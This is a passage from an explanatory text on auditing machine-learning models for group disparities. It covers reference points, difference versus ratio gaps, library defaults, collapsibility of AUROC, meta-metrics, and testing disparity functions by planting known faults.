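The top groups were also tiny, with 23 visits in the first run and 10 in the second, so a few patients may have set the scale for every other group. To compare runs, an auditor needs the raw scores or a constant divisor. Panigutti and colleagues use average ranks to compare the skewed model with a third one trained on an equally large random sample. Ranks avoid the problem of scale, but a group's rank can still improve just because other groups got worse.

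Normalisation can even change the order of groups within a run if the auditor combines several measures. Suppose group X has a false negative rate of 0.20 and a false positive rate of 0.10, while Y has 0.10 and 0.18. The auditor divides each rate by the highest value for any group and adds the results. X scores 1.56 and Y scores 1.50, so X is worse. Adding a group Z with rates of 0.80 and 0.05 raises the highest false negative rate to 0.80, which shrinks that part of the score for X and Y. X falls to 0.81 and Y to 1.13, so Y is now worse. Fixed weights for the two rates would have prevented this.

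### Checks for a custom function

An auditor can find most of these faults by running the function on altered data before using it:

1. Replace the predictions with the true outcomes. Every group should get the same, best possible score. The distance between one group's outputs and everyone's fails this check when base rates differ.
2. Turn some correct predictions into errors. The group's score should never improve. In group C of the scan example, the Wasserstein distance between predictions and outcomes is 0.09, and it falls to 0 if the model misses another 90 ill people.
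3. Try a group with nobody ill, one with everybody ill, and one in which the model flags nobody. The function should return a number or a clear warning.
4. Copy every case in one group ten times and leave the other groups alone. That group's score should stay the same unless the auditor has chosen to give size a weight.
5. Delete a group that doesn't overlap with the others. The remaining groups should keep their order, and for comparisons between runs they should keep their scores as well.
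6. Shuffle the rows of the table and sort again. If any group changes rank, the function needs a rule for ties.

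## Reference points, differences, ratios and summary figures

A disparity score measures how far a group is from some reference point, and the auditor has to choose that point. FairLens uses perfect prediction. An auditor could instead compare a group with a named group, the best-served group, the average or everybody outside the group. Keppel and colleagues illustrate most of these options with US infant mortality rates for 2000. The table gives the gap between each group's rate and each reference point, in deaths per 1,000 births. (The last column isn't in their report, but it follows from their counts of births and deaths.)

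| Mother's group | Rate | Largest group (5.7) | Best group (4.9) | Mean of groups (7.6) | Total population (6.9) | Official target (4.5) | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.6 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| American Indian | 8.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| White | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 | −1.9 | −1.2 | 1.2 | −2.8 |
| Hispanic | 5.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −2.0 | −1.3 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
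| Asian | 4.9 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −2.7 | −2.0 | 0.4 | −2.1 |

The order of the groups is the same for the first five reference points, because each is a single number subtracted from every rate. But the choice of reference point changes which groups seem to have a problem. All five groups fall short of the target, while only two fall short of the rate for the total population.

Comparing each group with everyone else changes the ranking. White infants move from third worst to best, ahead of Asian infants, even though Asian infants have a lower death rate. This happens because "everyone else" is a different set of infants for each group. For white infants, that set includes all the Black infants and none of the white majority, so its death rate is unusually high.

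### The case for each reference point

A fixed target does not change when the model or the population changes. People also have to choose it deliberately, so others can ask them to defend it. The target can be below perfection. For example, a hospital could require a sensitivity of 0.90 for every group. Keppel and colleagues warn against comparing gaps across indicators whose targets were set by different criteria. This warning also applies to an audit that sets a strict target for sensitivity and a lenient one for specificity.

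A named reference group suits a question about two particular groups, such as whether a credit model works worse for women than for men. IBM's *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric* (2025), for example, compares the share of favourable outcomes in "monitored" groups with the share in reference groups. The largest group usually has the most stable rate, but smaller groups often have better rates. When there are only two groups, Keppel and colleagues recommend using the better rate as the reference.

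When the best group is the reference point, every gap has the same sign and shows how far a group falls short of a result the model already achieves. Healthy People 2010, the US programme that set the infant mortality target, measured disparities from the best group to emphasise how much improvement was possible. But the best group may be small, and it may change from one year or place to the next. In an audit of hundreds of groups, the best is likely to be a tiny one where the model happened to make no mistakes.

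The rate for the total population is more stable, and it stays the same whether the auditor divides people by sex, age or insurance. However, it shifts when group sizes change, even if the model's performance within each group doesn't. An unweighted mean of the group rates doesn't depend on group sizes, but a single outlier can shift it. Without the rate for Black infants, the mean in the table would be 6.1 instead of 7.6.

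Comparing a group with everyone else lets the auditor use standard tests for independent samples, because the two sets share no members. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses these tests for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, with a correction for the number of groups tested.

For ranking, the drawback is the effect of group size seen earlier with older and Medicaid patients. If a group makes up a share p of the population, then

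gap from everyone else = gap from the total population / (1 − p)

White infants were 59% of births, so leaving them out of the reference makes their gap about 2.4 times as large. The same change hardly affects the gap for Asian infants, who were 5% of births. For a true positive rate, the relevant share is the group's share of the people who are ill. An auditor can keep this effect out of the ranking by comparing all groups with one fixed reference and using everyone outside the group only for the significance test.

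### When differences and ratios disagree

An auditor can compare a group's error rate e with the chosen reference r by taking the difference, e − r, or the ratio, e / r. When r is the same for every group, both rise with e, so they rank the groups in the same order. If r is zero, the auditor can use only the difference, because the ratio is infinite or undefined.

The rankings can diverge when the reference varies. Suppose an auditor compares women with men of the same age:

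| | Women's error rate | Men's error rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 4.0 |
| Over 65 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.5 |

Older women are worse off by difference, with 100 extra errors per 1,000 women compared with 30 per 1,000 for younger women. But younger women are worse off by ratio, since their error rate is four times that of men their age. The difference shows how many more people are affected, while the ratio is more useful for detecting that something about the model works differently for younger women.

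The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts failures or successes, although the size of the difference does not. The accuracies are 0.96 against 0.99 for the younger pair and 0.70 against 0.80 for the older pair. These give ratios of 0.97 and 0.875, so older women now rank as worse off by ratio too.

Keppel and colleagues found this effect in data on breast cancer screening. Between 1990 and 1998, the gap between the shares of white and Hispanic women who had recently had a mammogram grew slightly, from 7.5 to 7.8 percentage points. As a percentage of the Hispanic rate, the gap shrank from 16.6% to 13.0%. But when calculated from the shares who had not had a recent mammogram, the relative gap grew from 13.7% to 19.6%. Keppel and colleagues recommend counting adverse events when comparing relative gaps across indicators. In an audit, this means using error rates rather than accuracies.

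Dropping the sign can also make differences and ratios rank groups differently, even with a fixed reference. Suppose the reference error rate is 0.20 and groups A and B have rates of 0.10 and 0.32. The absolute differences are 0.10 and 0.12, so B ranks first. If the auditor inverts ratios below 1, the ratios are 2.0 and 1.6, and A ranks first even though its error rate is half the reference rate. An auditor looking for badly served groups should keep the sign.

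Differences and ratios can move in opposite directions over time. From 1990 to 2000, the absolute gap between Black and Asian infant mortality fell from 10.3 to 8.7 deaths per 1,000, while the relative gap rose from 156% to 178%. Both rates fell, but the Asian rate fell by a larger proportion. Retraining a model could produce the same pattern, so comparisons between versions should report both the difference and the ratio.

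Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, argue for the ratio as the default. They give the example of a recidivism model with false positive rates of 0.02 for Black people and 0.01 for white people. The difference of 0.01 looks negligible, yet the model wrongly labels Black people as high-risk twice as often. They define the ratio gap as 1 minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, and show that

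ratio gap = difference / larger rate

Since no rate exceeds 1, the ratio gap is never smaller than the difference, so limiting the ratio gap to 0.1 also limits the difference to 0.1. The reverse doesn't hold, because rates of 0.01 and 0 differ by only 0.01 but have a ratio gap of 1.

One experiment used 1.5 million random logistic regressions for each setting on COMPAS and on LIAR, a dataset of true and false political statements. For accuracy, the gap measured as a difference and the gap measured as a ratio rose together in almost a straight line. For false positive and false negative rates, a given difference could occur with a wide range of ratios.

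The bound is correct, but it doesn't show which gap is more important. Rates of 0.0002 and 0.0001 have the same ratio gap as rates of 0.40 and 0.20, although the first pair differs by one false alarm per 10,000 people and the second by 2,000. An auditor deciding where to work first will often care about this difference. Few researchers seem to have considered the question. Yeh and colleagues asked five teams that had used one of the two methods in training why they chose it, and all five had chosen the difference because earlier papers did.

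### What audit software computes by default

Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, calculates a chosen measure for each group and summarizes the results as a difference or a ratio. By default, the difference is the highest group value minus the lowest, and the ratio is the lowest divided by the highest. The "to_overall" setting instead compares each group's value with the value for the whole dataset and returns the largest absolute gap.

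Guardian AI, a similar package, has different defaults. It compares each group with the rest of the population, takes the absolute difference, and averages over the groups, according to Oracle's documentation page, *Fairness*. Users can choose the maximum instead of the average.

In the scan example, the true positive rates are 0.80 for group A, 0.50 for B and 0.90 for C, and 0.80 for everyone together. The same model then gets any of these figures:

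| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairlearn, default difference | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Fairlearn, difference to overall | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Guardian AI, default | mean of 0, 0.34 and 0.15 = 0.16 |
| Guardian AI, maximum | 0.34 |

A company with a limit of 0.20 would pass this model with one package and fail it with the other. A report that gives "the true positive rate disparity" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the package and the settings.

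The unsigned figures can also point to the wrong group. In the scan example, the overall false positive rate is 0.129. Group A's rate is 0.071 above it and group B's is 0.073 below it, so the largest absolute gap belongs to B, the group with the fewest false alarms per healthy person. Because the result is a single number, the auditor would have to look at the group values to notice this.

Fairlearn keeps each group's metric value in a table called "by_group". Guardian AI returns each group's comparison separately if the user switches off averaging. By default these comparisons are absolute gaps, so they don't show whether a group is above or below everyone else. Fairlearn also accepts "control features", such as age bracket, and calculates a separate disparity within each bracket.

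### Collapsibility

The overall value makes most sense as a reference when it is a weighted average of the group values. A measure is collapsible if this holds for groups that don't overlap. Accuracy is collapsible, with group sizes as the weights. The three scan groups have 1,000 people each, so the overall accuracy is the plain average of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85, which is 0.85.

The same reasoning applies to every measure that divides one count by another, with the denominators as weights. The weight is the number of ill people for the true positive rate, the number of people flagged for precision, and 2TP + FP + FN for F1. In the scan example, the F1 weights are 1,000, 200 and 690, and the weighted average of the group scores 0.80, 0.50 and 0.78 is the overall F1 of 0.76.

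There is a catch for anybody comparing two models. Group sizes and numbers of ill people are the same for both, so a model with higher accuracy in every group also has higher accuracy overall. The number of people flagged depends on the model, and precision can therefore reverse:

| | First group | Second group | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 9 of 10 flagged are ill (0.90) | 36 of 90 (0.40) | 0.45 |
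| Model 2 | 72 of 90 (0.80) | 3 of 10 (0.30) | 0.75 |

Model 1 is more precise in both groups but much less precise overall, because most of the people it flags are in the group where precision is low. The ranking of models by F1 can reverse for the same reason.

AUROC isn't collapsible at all, because the overall figure compares every ill person with every healthy person, including pairs from different groups, which no group's own AUROC includes. Suppose a model scores healthy people 4 and ill people 5 in one group, and healthy people 8 and ill people 9 in another. It separates ill from healthy perfectly within each group, so both groups have an AUROC of 1.0. But it scores the second group's healthy people above the first group's ill people. If the groups are equal in size and half of each is ill, a quarter of all pairs of one ill and one healthy person are in the wrong order, so the overall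 AUROC is 0.75.

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) extends this construction to K equal groups, where the overall AUROC is 1/2 + 1/(2K). With ten groups it is 0.55, hardly better than chance, although the AUROC within every group is perfect.

The overall value can also be higher than every group's. If a model gives everyone in group A a risk of 0.5 and everyone in group B a risk of 0.1, its AUROC is 0.5 in each group, since its scores don't separate ill people from healthy ones in either. Across both groups together the AUROC is 0.74, because ill people are more common in A. An auditor who measures each group's shortfall from the overall AUROC can still rank the groups correctly, since the reference is fixed, but a shortfall doesn't show that a group fares worse than the others, because every group can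 have one.

One model can have a higher AUROC than another in every group but a lower AUROC overall. Movahhedrad and colleagues give an example with three groups, in which the first model has a perfect AUROC in each group and the second scores 0.708 however the groups are mixed. The first model also scores higher on any mixture of two groups, where its AUROC is at least 0.75, but it falls to 0.667 when all three groups are mixed in equal proportions.

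They looked for such reversals in 35 methods for estimating how uncertain a language model is about its answers, using 11,019 answers across four tasks. In half of the data, 239 pairs of methods had the same winner on all four tasks, but in 66 of those pairs the other method won on some mix of the tasks. The finding depends on how answers are marked, since only 13 of 62 such reversals in the other half held up under all three ways of marking answers as correct. In a second test, on methods for detecting an image classifier's mistakes, 15 comparisons had the same winner across four families of image corruption, and none of them could reverse.

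Replacing each score with its rank within its group removed all 66 reversals, but it also discards real information if one group is at higher risk than another. Whether to do this depends on how people use the model. A hospital that scans the highest-risk patients from a single list needs to compare patients across groups, so it should look at the overall AUROC as well. If each clinic ranks only its own patients, the average of the AUROCs within clinics is more relevant.

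### From ranking groups to ranking models

Developers choosing between models often want one fairness figure for each. They need a meta-metric to condense the group results, and the usual choice is the worst gap. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, divide the construction of a meta-metric into three steps:

1. Compare. The developer takes the gap between every pair of groups, or between each group and the population average, as a difference or a ratio. (They call the comparison of all pairs "one-vs-all", although it is not a comparison with everyone else.)
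2. Weight. This step is optional. Weights can favour large groups, whose results are more reliable, or small ones, which are easier to overlook. They can also count a gap more heavily when the two groups differ in several attributes.
3. Aggregate. The developer can add up the gaps, square them first so that large ones count for more, take the largest, or count how many exceed a limit. An ordered weighted average sorts the gaps by size and gives each position its own weight, so it can focus on, say, the worst tenth.

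Mutual information skips the comparison and measures directly how much a person's group reveals about the model's prediction.

Three invented models, similar to examples that Monnier and colleagues use, show why the steps matter. Each has four equal groups, and the first row gives their true positive rates:

| | Isolated | Split | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rates | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 |
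| Largest gap between two groups | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sum of gaps between pairs | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Square root of the summed squares | 1.39 | 1.60 | 1.21 |
| Share of pairs more than 0.1 apart | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| Largest gap from the average | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.425 |

The three models have the same worst gap between two groups, but the other measures rank them differently. The isolated model is fairest by the sum of gaps, the graded one by the squared gaps, and the split one by the largest gap from the average.

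The choice of meta-metric also changed the fairness ranking of real models. Monnier and colleagues trained seven standard classifiers on the Adult income data and measured the true positive rate in 10 groups defined by sex and race. Each classifier was the fairest by at least one meta-metric. A support vector classifier ranked fairest when judged by the largest gap between two groups or by mutual information, but least fair by every count of gaps above a limit. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since a few of the groups probably contain very few high earners.

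To measure disagreement more generally, they generated 1,000 random sets of group results and ranked them with several meta-metrics. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four groups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.49 means that two meta-metrics disagree about roughly one pair in four. Agreement mostly fell further as they increased the number of groups to 20. The meta-metrics may agree more or less than this on real models, which tend to do worse on the same groups, a pattern that random results lack.

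Weighting by group size can reverse a comparison too. Keppel and colleagues compared Maine and Mississippi by the percentage of mothers in each racial or ethnic group who had no prenatal care in the first three months. The entries are average gaps in percentage points:

| Average gap | Maine | Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| From the best group, unweighted | 8.0 | 10.8 |
| From the total population, unweighted | 7.7 | 5.7 |
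| From the total population, weighted by births | 0.9 | 9.0 |

Maine looks more unequal only in the second row. White mothers had 95% of its births, so the state's overall rate is close to theirs and far from the other groups' rates. Weighting by births almost eliminates Maine's gap and hides the very high rate among American Indian mothers, who had less than 1% of the births. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that subgroup fairness, an approach to auditing many overlapping groups, also weights each disparity by the group's size. This limits the influence of chance results in small groups, but it can hide a serious failure in one of them.

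### Choosing a meta-metric

Monnier and colleagues advise developers to decide first which pattern of inequality would be worst in their setting. If it is one group left far behind, they suggest using the largest gap from the average or counting the pairs of groups whose gap exceeds a high limit. If it is a population split into blocks, they suggest summing the gaps from the average. If it is widespread small inequalities, they suggest summing the gaps between all pairs or counting the pairs whose gap exceeds a low limit.

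They apply this to two datasets. For COMPAS, where a false positive could mean wrongful imprisonment, they suggest false positive rates and the count with a high limit, so that no group bears a much higher risk than the others. For Adult, where the concern is broad income inequality, they suggest the share of people predicted to earn a high income and the sum of gaps between all pairs.

The advice to start from the harm is sensible, but counting the pairs whose gap exceeds the limit is a poor choice for COMPAS. One isolated group among n appears in n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a share of 2/n. That is half the pairs with four groups but only 5% with 40, however badly the model treats the isolated group. The count also doesn't change when a gap already above the limit grows. The largest gap from the average avoids both problems.

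These meta-metrics measure only inequality, so a model with a true positive rate of 0.5 in every group gets a perfect score. A developer should therefore report the worst group's result alongside any gap. When groups are small, sampling error also tends to make a model's performance look more unequal than it is, as Lum and colleagues show.

### Reporting the full table

The alternative is to publish the results for every group. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) evaluates models that predict deaths among hospital patients. For each combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance, it reports the number of patients, the number of deaths, and several measures including sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, rather than condensing the evaluation into one fairness score. Keppel and colleagues accept summary figures for comparing whole populations, but say that people should always interpret them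 together with the group rates.

Monnier and colleagues object that such tables are hard to read and don't suit automated decisions. A program that selects among hundreds of models needs a single number, and so does a training method that penalises unfairness. They also doubt that most practitioners would weigh up a large table carefully.

This is a good reason to calculate a summary figure, but not to withhold the table. Readers can calculate any of the gaps above from each group's counts, but they can't recover the group results from a single figure. The table also lets readers who disagree with the developer's meta-metric apply a different one. It would show that the isolated and split models differ only in the third group, whose true positive rate is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other.

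## Testing a disparity function on a known fault

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows which group the model serves worst, so the auditor can't check whether a disparity function ranked the right group first. The auditor can instead test the function by deliberately damaging a model in a way known to affect a particular group. A good disparity function should then move that group up the ranking.

The test has four steps:

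1. Plant a fault that affects one group, for example by removing most of its members from the training data.
2. Train a baseline model without the fault on the same amount of data.
3. Score and rank the groups under both models, using the same test data and every disparity function under consideration.
4. Compare how far each function moves the affected group, and how far it moves the others.

The training sets should be the same size because a model trained on less data tends to perform worse for every group. The baseline also shows which groups the model performed poorly for before the fault was introduced.

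An auditor can also plant a fault without retraining, by editing a finished model's predictions. In *FairTree*, Debelak (2026) trained a model to predict high earners in the Adult dataset. He then shifted its predictions for people under 25 and added random noise to its predictions for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. He included an attribute with randomly shuffled values, so that any finding about it would be a false alarm. Editing lets the auditor set the exact size of the fault and takes little compute to repeat, but the result may not resemble faults that arise in practice. Removing training data is more realistic, but its effect on the group is hard to predict.

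With images, the auditor can adjust the strength of a fault. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes adding a mark to a share p of the training images that show a disease and to a share 1 − p of those that don't. At p = 0.5 the mark carries no information about the disease, but as p approaches 1 the model can learn to use the mark instead of signs of the disease. The test images always use p = 0.5. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* reports a test with two marks on chest X-rays, a vertical line and a tag. A method for discovering groups separated all four combinations of the marks and recovered their differences in accuracy, although it was not given any information about the marks. This was an easy case because the marks were designed to have a strong effect.

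### The FairLens validation

Panigutti and colleagues ran a planted-fault test on Doctor AI. They set aside a fifth of the MIMIC-IV data for testing and drew two training sets from the rest. For the biased model, they removed 90% of the patients with "Other" insurance, meaning neither Medicare nor Medicaid. For the baseline, they drew a random sample of the same size, which kept the original mix of patients.

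"Other" was the largest insurance type, making up 47% of the audit data according to the 2020 preprint by Panigutti and colleagues, compared with 41% for Medicare and 12% for Medicaid. If the training data had the same mix, the removal reduced "Other" to about 8% of the training set and shrank the set by about 42%.

Overall performance barely registered the skew:

| Model | Recall@10 | Recall@20 | Recall@30 |
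|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full training set | 0.481 | 0.623 | 0.712 |
| Baseline | 0.454 | 0.591 | 0.683 |
| Biased | 0.449 | 0.586 | 0.671 |

Most of the fall from the original model also occurs in the baseline, so it comes from having less data.

They then scored every group with disparity@30, the Wasserstein distance between its predicted and recorded diagnoses, and averaged the ranks of the groups with each insurance type. Rank 1 is the worst:

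| Insurance | Mean rank, baseline | Mean rank, biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 107.82 | 119.09 |
| Other | 111.24 | 93.97 |
| Medicaid | 143.75 | 155.04 |

"Other" moved from second to first. Panigutti and colleagues also compared the measures directly for each insurance type. Recall@k and micro-AUC (the AUROC over all visit-diagnosis pairs) stayed almost constant or fell slightly, while the Wasserstein score rose clearly for "Other" at k = 20 and k = 30. They plot these results without giving the values. They conclude that FairLens detects the planted bias "as long as the right measure is selected".

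An auditor who looked only at the large groups in the ranking would have missed the planted fault. Panigutti and colleagues list the worst group in each of nine size bands, and "Other" insurance appears in four of them. The highest scores are for groups of children under 15 with "Other" insurance, which contain 10 and 57 visits. In the three bands above 1,500 visits, the worst groups are all women over 65, either on Medicare or with any insurance.

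### How much the validation supports

The experiment shows that the Wasserstein distance responded to one fault in one model trained on one database. It doesn't show that the distance is the better measure in general. It also compares the distance only with recall and micro-AUC, so it provides no evidence about accuracy, F1 or the false positive rate.

Panigutti and colleagues report one biased model and one baseline, and mention no repeats with other random seeds. The seed controls the random parts of training, such as the model's starting values. In *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a case study of image classification, changing the seed affected group accuracy more than changing the hyperparameters did. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reports that gaps in error rates between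 groups can vary widely even within a single training run, after accuracy has settled and while F1 stays fairly stable.

In the baseline, "Other" was only 3.4 places behind Medicare, so a different seed might have put it first without any fault. Its lead of 25 places in the biased model is more convincing evidence of the fault than the swap in order. An auditor would need several baselines to judge that lead, because the differences among them show how far the mean ranks move when there is no fault.

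Repeats would also make the comparison between measures fairer. Overall recall@30 fell by 0.012 from the baseline to the biased model. If the whole fall came from "Other", which makes up 47% of the data, recall for that group fell by about 0.026. That fall looks small on a plot but could be many times recall's variation between seeds, while a visible rise in the distance could be within the distance's own variation. The auditor should divide each measure's change by its spread across baselines before deciding which one detected the fault.

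The equal training sizes create another difficulty. The baseline lost 42% of its patients of every insurance type, whereas the biased model kept all the Medicare and Medicaid patients and so trained on about 1.7 times as many of them. If that made it predict better for them, "Other" would rise in the ranking even if the predictions for "Other" patients hadn't changed. The higher raw scores for "Other" suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Comparing the biased model with the original model would help, because their training data differ only in the "Other" patients removed from the biased model's set.

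The removal also took out almost all patients under 15. Panigutti and colleagues noticed this and count the high scores for children as a second bias that FairLens detected. But the loss of these patients makes the insurance result harder to interpret, because every group counts equally in the mean ranks, whether it has 10 visits or several thousand. If a tenth of the "Other" groups were groups of children and each climbed 170 places, the mean rank would improve by 17, the full observed change, even if no other group moved. An auditor could avoid the problem by removing only adults, or by calculating the mean ranks for adults alone.

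Debelak shows that correlated attributes can easily mislead an audit. In one of his simulations, an essay grader marked one topic too harshly, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. His more powerful test found a problem in every dataset but identified the topic as the cause in only 66%.

### Whether the fault did any harm

If recall stays flat, it may be insensitive to the fault, or the model may still find the patients' diagnoses about as well as before. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that removing a group from the training data sometimes doesn't affect the model's accuracy for that group. They fine-tuned image and text classifiers on datasets of a fixed size, varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, and averaged the results of nine runs. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether they made up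 none or all of its fine-tuning data. A skin-lesion model, by contrast, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was trained without any of them.

Alloula and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how differently the model represents the groups internally before fine-tuning. If it represents them similarly, what it learns from one group also works for the other. Neither a group's share of the earlier training data nor the model's initial performance on that group reliably predicted the effect.

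The Wasserstein distance could rise in FairLens without any change in recall, because recall doesn't depend on which wrong diagnoses fill the rest of the model's list. A model trained mainly on Medicare patients, most of whom are older, might fill those places with heart disease where the baseline listed complications of pregnancy. The predicted diagnoses would then look less like those of the group. This matters much more if doctors read the whole list than if they use it only to check that they haven't overlooked something. The auditor should establish how doctors use the list before the test, because that determines whether a disparity function ought to detect the change.

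### Faults that favour other measures

A fair comparison needs several kinds of fault, including some that the preferred measure is likely to miss. Take an invented group of 1,000 people, 200 of whom are ill. The unaltered model has 160 true positives, 40 false negatives and 40 false positives. Each row of the table changes its predictions in one way, and higher scores are worse:

| Change to the predictions | 1 − accuracy | 1 − F1 | False negative rate | Wasserstein |
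|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Miss 40 more ill people | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Flag 40 more healthy people | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Both of the above | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Remove all 40 false alarms | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Halve every risk below the threshold | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

When the model makes both extra misses and extra false alarms, they cancel in the Wasserstein distance, which stays at 0 although the number of errors has doubled. A validation that used only this fault would make accuracy and F1 look like good measures and the distance look useless. Removing the false alarms improves the model but worsens the distance, so it is worth planting an improvement as well as a fault. Halving the low risks changes none of the four scores. It doesn't change the AUROC either, because the ranking of people by risk stays the same.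 A comparison of predicted risks with observed rates would detect the change.

Debelak's main simulations test this kind of contrast. He generated 500 essay grades at a time and planted a fault in half of them. Either the grader's errors shifted in one direction (a bias fault), or they became more scattered around the same average (a variance fault), or both. His test sorts the essays by an attribute and keeps a running total of each error minus the average error. If the total drifts far from zero, the errors depend on the attribute. A second running total does the same for squared errors, which detects scatter. He compared the method with SliceLine, an older tool that searches for groups with high average loss, here the squared error:

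| Planted fault | Debelak: bias only | Debelak: variance only | Debelak: both | Debelak: neither | SliceLine: any problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 89% | 0% | 5% | 6% | 49% |
| Variance | 0% | 83% | 2% | 14% | 99% |
| Both | 10% | 7% | 80% | 3% | 100% |
| None | 2% | 2% | 0% | 96% | 5% |

The running total of signed errors almost never detected the variance faults, because positive and negative errors cancel. SliceLine found nearly all the variance faults but only half the bias faults. Testing only one kind of fault could have made either approach look better, depending on the kind chosen.

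SliceLine's results also depended on its settings. With the default threshold it found nothing, so the table uses a more sensitive one. In another of Debelak's simulations, that setting flagged a problem in 94% of fault-free datasets of 100 essays, which shows that detection rates mean little without a fault-free control.

The auditor can also vary which group the fault affects. *Representation Matters* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers removed one study at a time from pooled training data, retrained the model and measured how performance changed on every study. Performance on the removed study generally fell, but adding data from other studies did not always help. A similar version of the FairLens test would remove each insurance type and each ethnic group in turn, and count how often each function moved the removed group up its ranking.

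### Unfairness trees

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, used planted faults to test a method that searches for badly served groups itself. Their unfairness tree repeatedly splits patients by whichever attribute is most strongly linked to errors in the predicted risks. For each attribute Z, it compares how the actual illnesses and the predicted risks build up as Z increases:

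T = max over z of | (illnesses with Z ≤ z) / (all illnesses) − (predicted risk with Z ≤ z) / (all predicted risk) |

T is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Suppose a model predicts 20 illnesses among men and 30 among women, and 30 occur in each group. Men have 40% of the predicted illnesses and 50% of the actual ones, so T is 0.10. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, the method shuffles outcomes among patients 500 times, keeping each outcome with its prediction and leaving patients' attributes in place. It splits on the attribute with the smallest p-value, if that p-value is low enough, and then repeats the search within each subgroup. Treatment can prevent an outcome that the model predicted, so the method uses estimates of what would have happened under a reference treatment.

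The tree can't detect an error that is proportionally the same for everyone. If 22 men and 33 women fell ill, the model would have underestimated the cases in both groups, but men would make up 40% of both the predicted and actual cases, so T would be 0. Neher and Wolfson accept this because they want to find differences between groups. An auditor who measures every group against perfect prediction would need another check to detect this error.

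For the simulations, they gave artificial patients ten attributes, two of which marked the affected groups. The largest fault raised the log-odds of the predicted risk by 0.2 in one group, 0.1 in the other and 0.5 for people in both. Somebody in both groups with a true risk of 20% would get a prediction of 29%. The fault applied to everybody in these groups, only to those who would stay well without treatment, or only to those who would fall ill. The detection rates come from 500 datasets of 1,000 patients. The last column, from datasets of 10,000, divides the AUROC of people in both groups by that of people in neither:

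| Who gets a higher predicted risk | Tree makes any split | Tree finds an affected attribute | AUROC ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no fault) | 5% | – | 1.00 |
| Everybody in the groups | 94% | 92% | 1.00 |
| Only those who would stay well | 63% | 50% | 0.86 |
| Only those who would fall ill | 17% | 13% | 1.12 |

When the fault affected everybody in the groups, the tree nearly always found it, while the AUROC within each group hardly changed. The AUROC was much more informative when only healthy people's risks went up, because more healthy people then ranked above ill people.

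Raising the predicted risk only for people who will fall ill makes them easier to tell from healthy people, so the AUROC improves by 12%. Neher and Wolfson count this as unfairness because the model performs differently across groups. But the affected group may be better served than before, so an auditor looking for the worst-served group would not want it to move up the ranking. The auditor should work out whom a planted fault hurts before using it.

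The tree did less well on smaller faults and on combinations of attributes. With 1,000 patients, it detected a fault half as large in 36% of datasets and one a quarter as large in 11%, even when the fault affected everyone in the groups. It identified the combination of both attributes in only 29% of datasets with the largest fault. Detection improved with more patients.

Neher and Wolfson also applied the tree to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from the GUSTO-I trial. The models had similar AUROCs, from 0.78 to 0.82, but the tree found large groups for which their predicted risks were too high or too low. For one model, predicted risk was too low for 5,013 patients outside the US who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and had waited a long time for relief from their symptoms. Changing the measure from calibration to the true positive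 rate or precision produced different groups. Many of the patterns recurred in held-out patients, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But nobody knows the models' true faults, so the trial data can't show which measure found the right groups. The simulations tested only the calibration version.

### KAISEN and failures that give no warning

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) planted faults to find out when each part of an audit stops working. They generated artificial patients for 16 diseases, with 12,000 per disease and three random seeds. The patients differed in 15 attributes, such as income, insurance and race. The models used these attributes only through proxies, which are clinical columns correlated with them.

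One part of the audit is meant to identify the cause of a gap between groups. Roy and colleagues planted two causes separately. In some cohorts, they inflated the proxy columns for the disadvantaged group without changing its true risk, so the model relied on misleading information. In others, they recorded the wrong outcome for about 40% of uninsured patients, compared with about 4% in the control cohorts. The diagnostic replaces the group's proxy values with those of a reference group and measures how much the predictions change. It also measures how far recorded outcomes differ from predictions, and compares both results with those from a fault-free cohort for the same disease and seed.

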